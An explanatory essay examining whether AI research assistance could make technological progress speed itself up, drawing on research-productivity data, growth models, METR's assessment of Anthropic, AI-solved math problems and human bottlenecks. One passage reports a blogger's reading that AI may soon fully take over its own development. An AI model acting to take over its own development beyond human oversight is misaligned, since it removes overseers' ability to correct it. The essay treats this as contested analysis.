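Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) measured research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by dividing the rate of improvement by the research effort spent on it. They estimated effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. For computer chips, they added up the relevant research spending of chip makers and their equipment suppliers.

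Transistor counts kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but research effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971. The industry sustained Moore's law by increasing human effort exponentially.

Research productivity also fell in the other fields:

| Field | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Time to halve |
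|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 years |
| Corn seed | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 years |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 years |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 14 years |

The figure for the whole economy could reflect companies spreading their research over more products. Each product would then get a smaller share of the effort, and total effort could rise without any field becoming harder. Bloom and colleagues studied single products to rule this out, and found the same decline in research productivity.

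Their main measure assumes that λ is 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers doubles their output. If output rises by less than that, part of the decline comes from crowding rather than harder problems. With λ at 0.75, the 18-fold rise in effort is equivalent to only about a ninefold rise. Companies also do research for reasons other than packing in more transistors, such as reducing power use, and the measure doesn't count those improvements.

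For Premise 4, the finding means that Moore's law would have slowed gradually without a growing research budget. With λ at 1, the chip data imply a φ of about 0.8. If research effort had stopped growing, the growth rate of transistor counts would have halved after about 15 years, from doubling every two years to doubling every four.

### Applying the equation to machine researchers

Each doubling of transistor counts raised the effort needed to maintain the pace by only about 14%, but there were so many doublings that research productivity in chips still fell quickly.

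If machines did all the research, and their research effort rose in proportion to transistor counts, λ + φ would therefore be about 1.8. Starting from the historical pace of Moore's law, transistor counts would become infinite in about three and a half years. If λ is one half, the same data imply a φ of 0.9, and transistor counts would become infinite in about seven years.

Nothing like this could happen to real chips, because transistors can't be smaller than atoms and new factories take years to build. But the calculation shows that growth in the model can explode even when ideas get harder to find. The model predicts an explosion, whatever the value of λ, if technology grew faster than research effort while people did the research. Chips meet this condition, since transistor counts grew about five times as fast as research effort.

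In the US economy as a whole, progress does not speed itself up. Productivity has grown more slowly than research effort, and Bloom and colleagues estimate that each doubling of productivity raises the effort needed to sustain the same growth rate about ninefold. Machine researchers could still speed up growth. If computing power per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, and research needed only computing power, this estimate implies long-run productivity growth of about 13% a year, compared with 1 or 2% in the past.

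Both calculations assume that doubling the computing doubles the research. If research ability grew only with the logarithm of computing, as Thorstad's argument about hardware suggests, a φ of 0.8 would not be enough for an explosion.

### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves gave a reason to expect a low φ. They argued that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, an effect they called the "complexity brake". They expected it to be strong in brain science, because evolution has shaped each part of the brain for its own purpose and researchers have to study the parts one by one. Computers might keep getting faster, but Allen and Greaves thought humanlike software would require a deep understanding of human thought, and that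 progress in this understanding does not follow Moore's law.

Kurzweil (2011) replied in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* that the brain's design must be simpler than his critics supposed. By his estimate, the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, about half of which concern the brain. Since the brain has trillions of connections, he concluded that it must consist largely of repeated patterns. He also denied that software progress is slow. Computers solved one production-planning problem about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

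The planning problem is only one favourable case. The size of the genome is a weak argument because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, especially when the result also depends on chemistry and years of learning.

Events since 2011 have not clearly proved either side right. Brain science has moved slowly, as Allen and Greaves expected, and it proved difficult to build a working simulation of even a worm's 302 neurons. But AI developers trained networks on data, and so largely avoided needing the deep understanding that Allen and Greaves thought necessary.

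### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs of acceleration in economic data. In his model, whether growth accelerates depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs, above all human labour. If they replace labour easily, companies buy more of them as they get cheaper. Because computers can multiply much faster than workers, economic growth speeds up and the owners of capital receive a growing share of income. If computers can't easily replace labour, the slow-growing inputs limit growth, and cheaper computing matters less and less.

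If a singularity were approaching, productivity growth should be speeding up, capital should be earning a rising share of income, and information technology should be making up a rising share of capital. The prices of capital goods should also be falling ever faster, and consumers should be spending more of their money on information products. Nordhaus found most of these signs absent. The shares of capital and information technology were rising, but so slowly that any singularity would be many decades away.

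The two signs that Nordhaus did find have since strengthened. The boom in AI investment points to a larger share for information technology. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The annual figure is on course to fall below half for the first time since records began in 1929.

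Productivity has not accelerated in the same way. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, reports that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That is close to the average since the 1940s. Results on the price test have even worsened, since computer memory costs several times as much as it did a year ago.

An acceleration would appear late in national statistics, however. If AI doubled the output of an industry that makes up 1% of the economy, total output would rise by only 1%. Feedback should be visible much earlier in AI research.

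### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, including test results for unreleased models.

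According to Infobae, METR guessed that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without that help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025.

The estimate depends on which models it includes. An earlier figure from Anthropic was 1.7, and including newer unreleased models raised it to 1.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for other reasonable ways of analysing the data, and 1.4 when the analysis covers models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests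 than other companies'. METR also noted that progress may have been unusually slow during the comparison period.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in informal polls in October, when some said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, and an experiment it ran in 2025 shows why. METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower, according to results quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Today's tools are far better, but people may still misjudge how much time they save.

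Even an accurate estimate of how much faster individuals work would overstate how much faster a company's research advances. Research also takes computing power for experiments, which doesn't increase when researchers work faster. In a July note on Anthropic, METR (2026) published a guess that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace. If the same relationship held at higher levels of productivity, making them 12 times as productive would raise the pace only about fourfold.

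The public can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the removals make the work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

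The redactions also cover much of the analysis most relevant to Premise 4, which concerns possible bottlenecks. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in this conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi nevertheless reads the report as a sign that AI may be less than a year from fully taking over its own development.

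A single doubling of the pace can't establish that progress speeds itself up. AI may have raised research effort by a fixed factor, as a good new tool would, and progress would then stay at the new rate. If each better model instead speeds up work on the next, the rate should keep rising. The public data cover only about a year since the doubling, which is too short to tell these two possibilities apart.

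Revenue provides another kind of feedback, because better models earn money that pays for more computing. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Combined revenue can grow faster than exponentially like this even if each company's growth rate stays constant. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and when two exponentials grow at different rates, the growth rate of their total rises as the faster one becomes a larger part of it.

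### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics offers a clearer measure of research output, because mathematicians agree on which problems are open and computers can check many of the proofs. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four.

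An older study, AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, found that half of notable conjectures were still open about 100 years after someone proposed them. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve about one of 100 problems every year and a half. The recent pace is roughly 90 times as fast.

In October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, about two thirds of them complete and most of the rest covering special cases. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each solution cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the models were not mainly searching for exceptions to general claims.

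These results show that machines can supply research effort on a large scale in a field that needs no laboratory, but not yet that the effort keeps compounding. OpenAI had given its models about 4,000 problems, and those still unsolved are probably harder on average. The number solved also can't keep growing exponentially, because a fixed list runs out. At the recent pace, the other 68 of the 100 most discussed problems would be solved in about a year.

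For progress to speed itself up, the results would also have to help build better machines. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 solutions. He expects some uses to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas, unless people leave that task to AI as well. Understanding them may take years because many of the papers are more than 100 pages long, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

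### Human speed as the limiting step

Other sciences have a similar backlog. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. The scientists estimated their own time savings, so the figure may be too high, but a growing backlog is consistent with ideas now arriving faster than people can test them.

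When people and machines work on a project together, the steps that machines can't speed up limit how fast the whole project can go. If these steps take a share h of the original time, and machines do everything else s times as fast, the project goes 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times as fast as before.

| Share of the time that machines can't shorten | Speed-up if machines do the rest 10 times as fast | Speed-up if the rest takes no time |
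|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 100 |

A reader of a post by Kwa applied the same reasoning to Anthropic's programmers. If they used to spend half their time on work other than writing code, and each piece of code still needs that work, even instant coding can at most double the amount of useful code they produce.

In the growth equation, such a limit prevents research effort, S, from rising indefinitely with technology. If people must still spend a fifth of the original time on every project, machines can raise S at most fivefold. After that, S is constant again unless more people join. With S constant and φ below 1, growth that began as hyperbolic would slow to less than exponential. More people could check more projects at once, but that doesn't help when each project needs the result of the one before.

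At Anthropic, the work left to humans is largely judgement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but remain much worse at choosing goals. If AI learns to choose goals too, the human share of the work shrinks and the maximum speed of progress rises. If that share halved every year, the maximum speed would double every year. How long human speed holds back progress therefore depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining human tasks, and we cannot infer that from past growth in computing.

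Some research steps would stay slow even if people weren't doing them. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, and a new variety of corn has to grow before anyone can weigh the harvest. Software research has few such delays, so feedback could speed it up more than hardware research. Kurzweil's forecasts of how much computing $1,000 will buy depend on chips, and better chips require new factories as well as new ideas.
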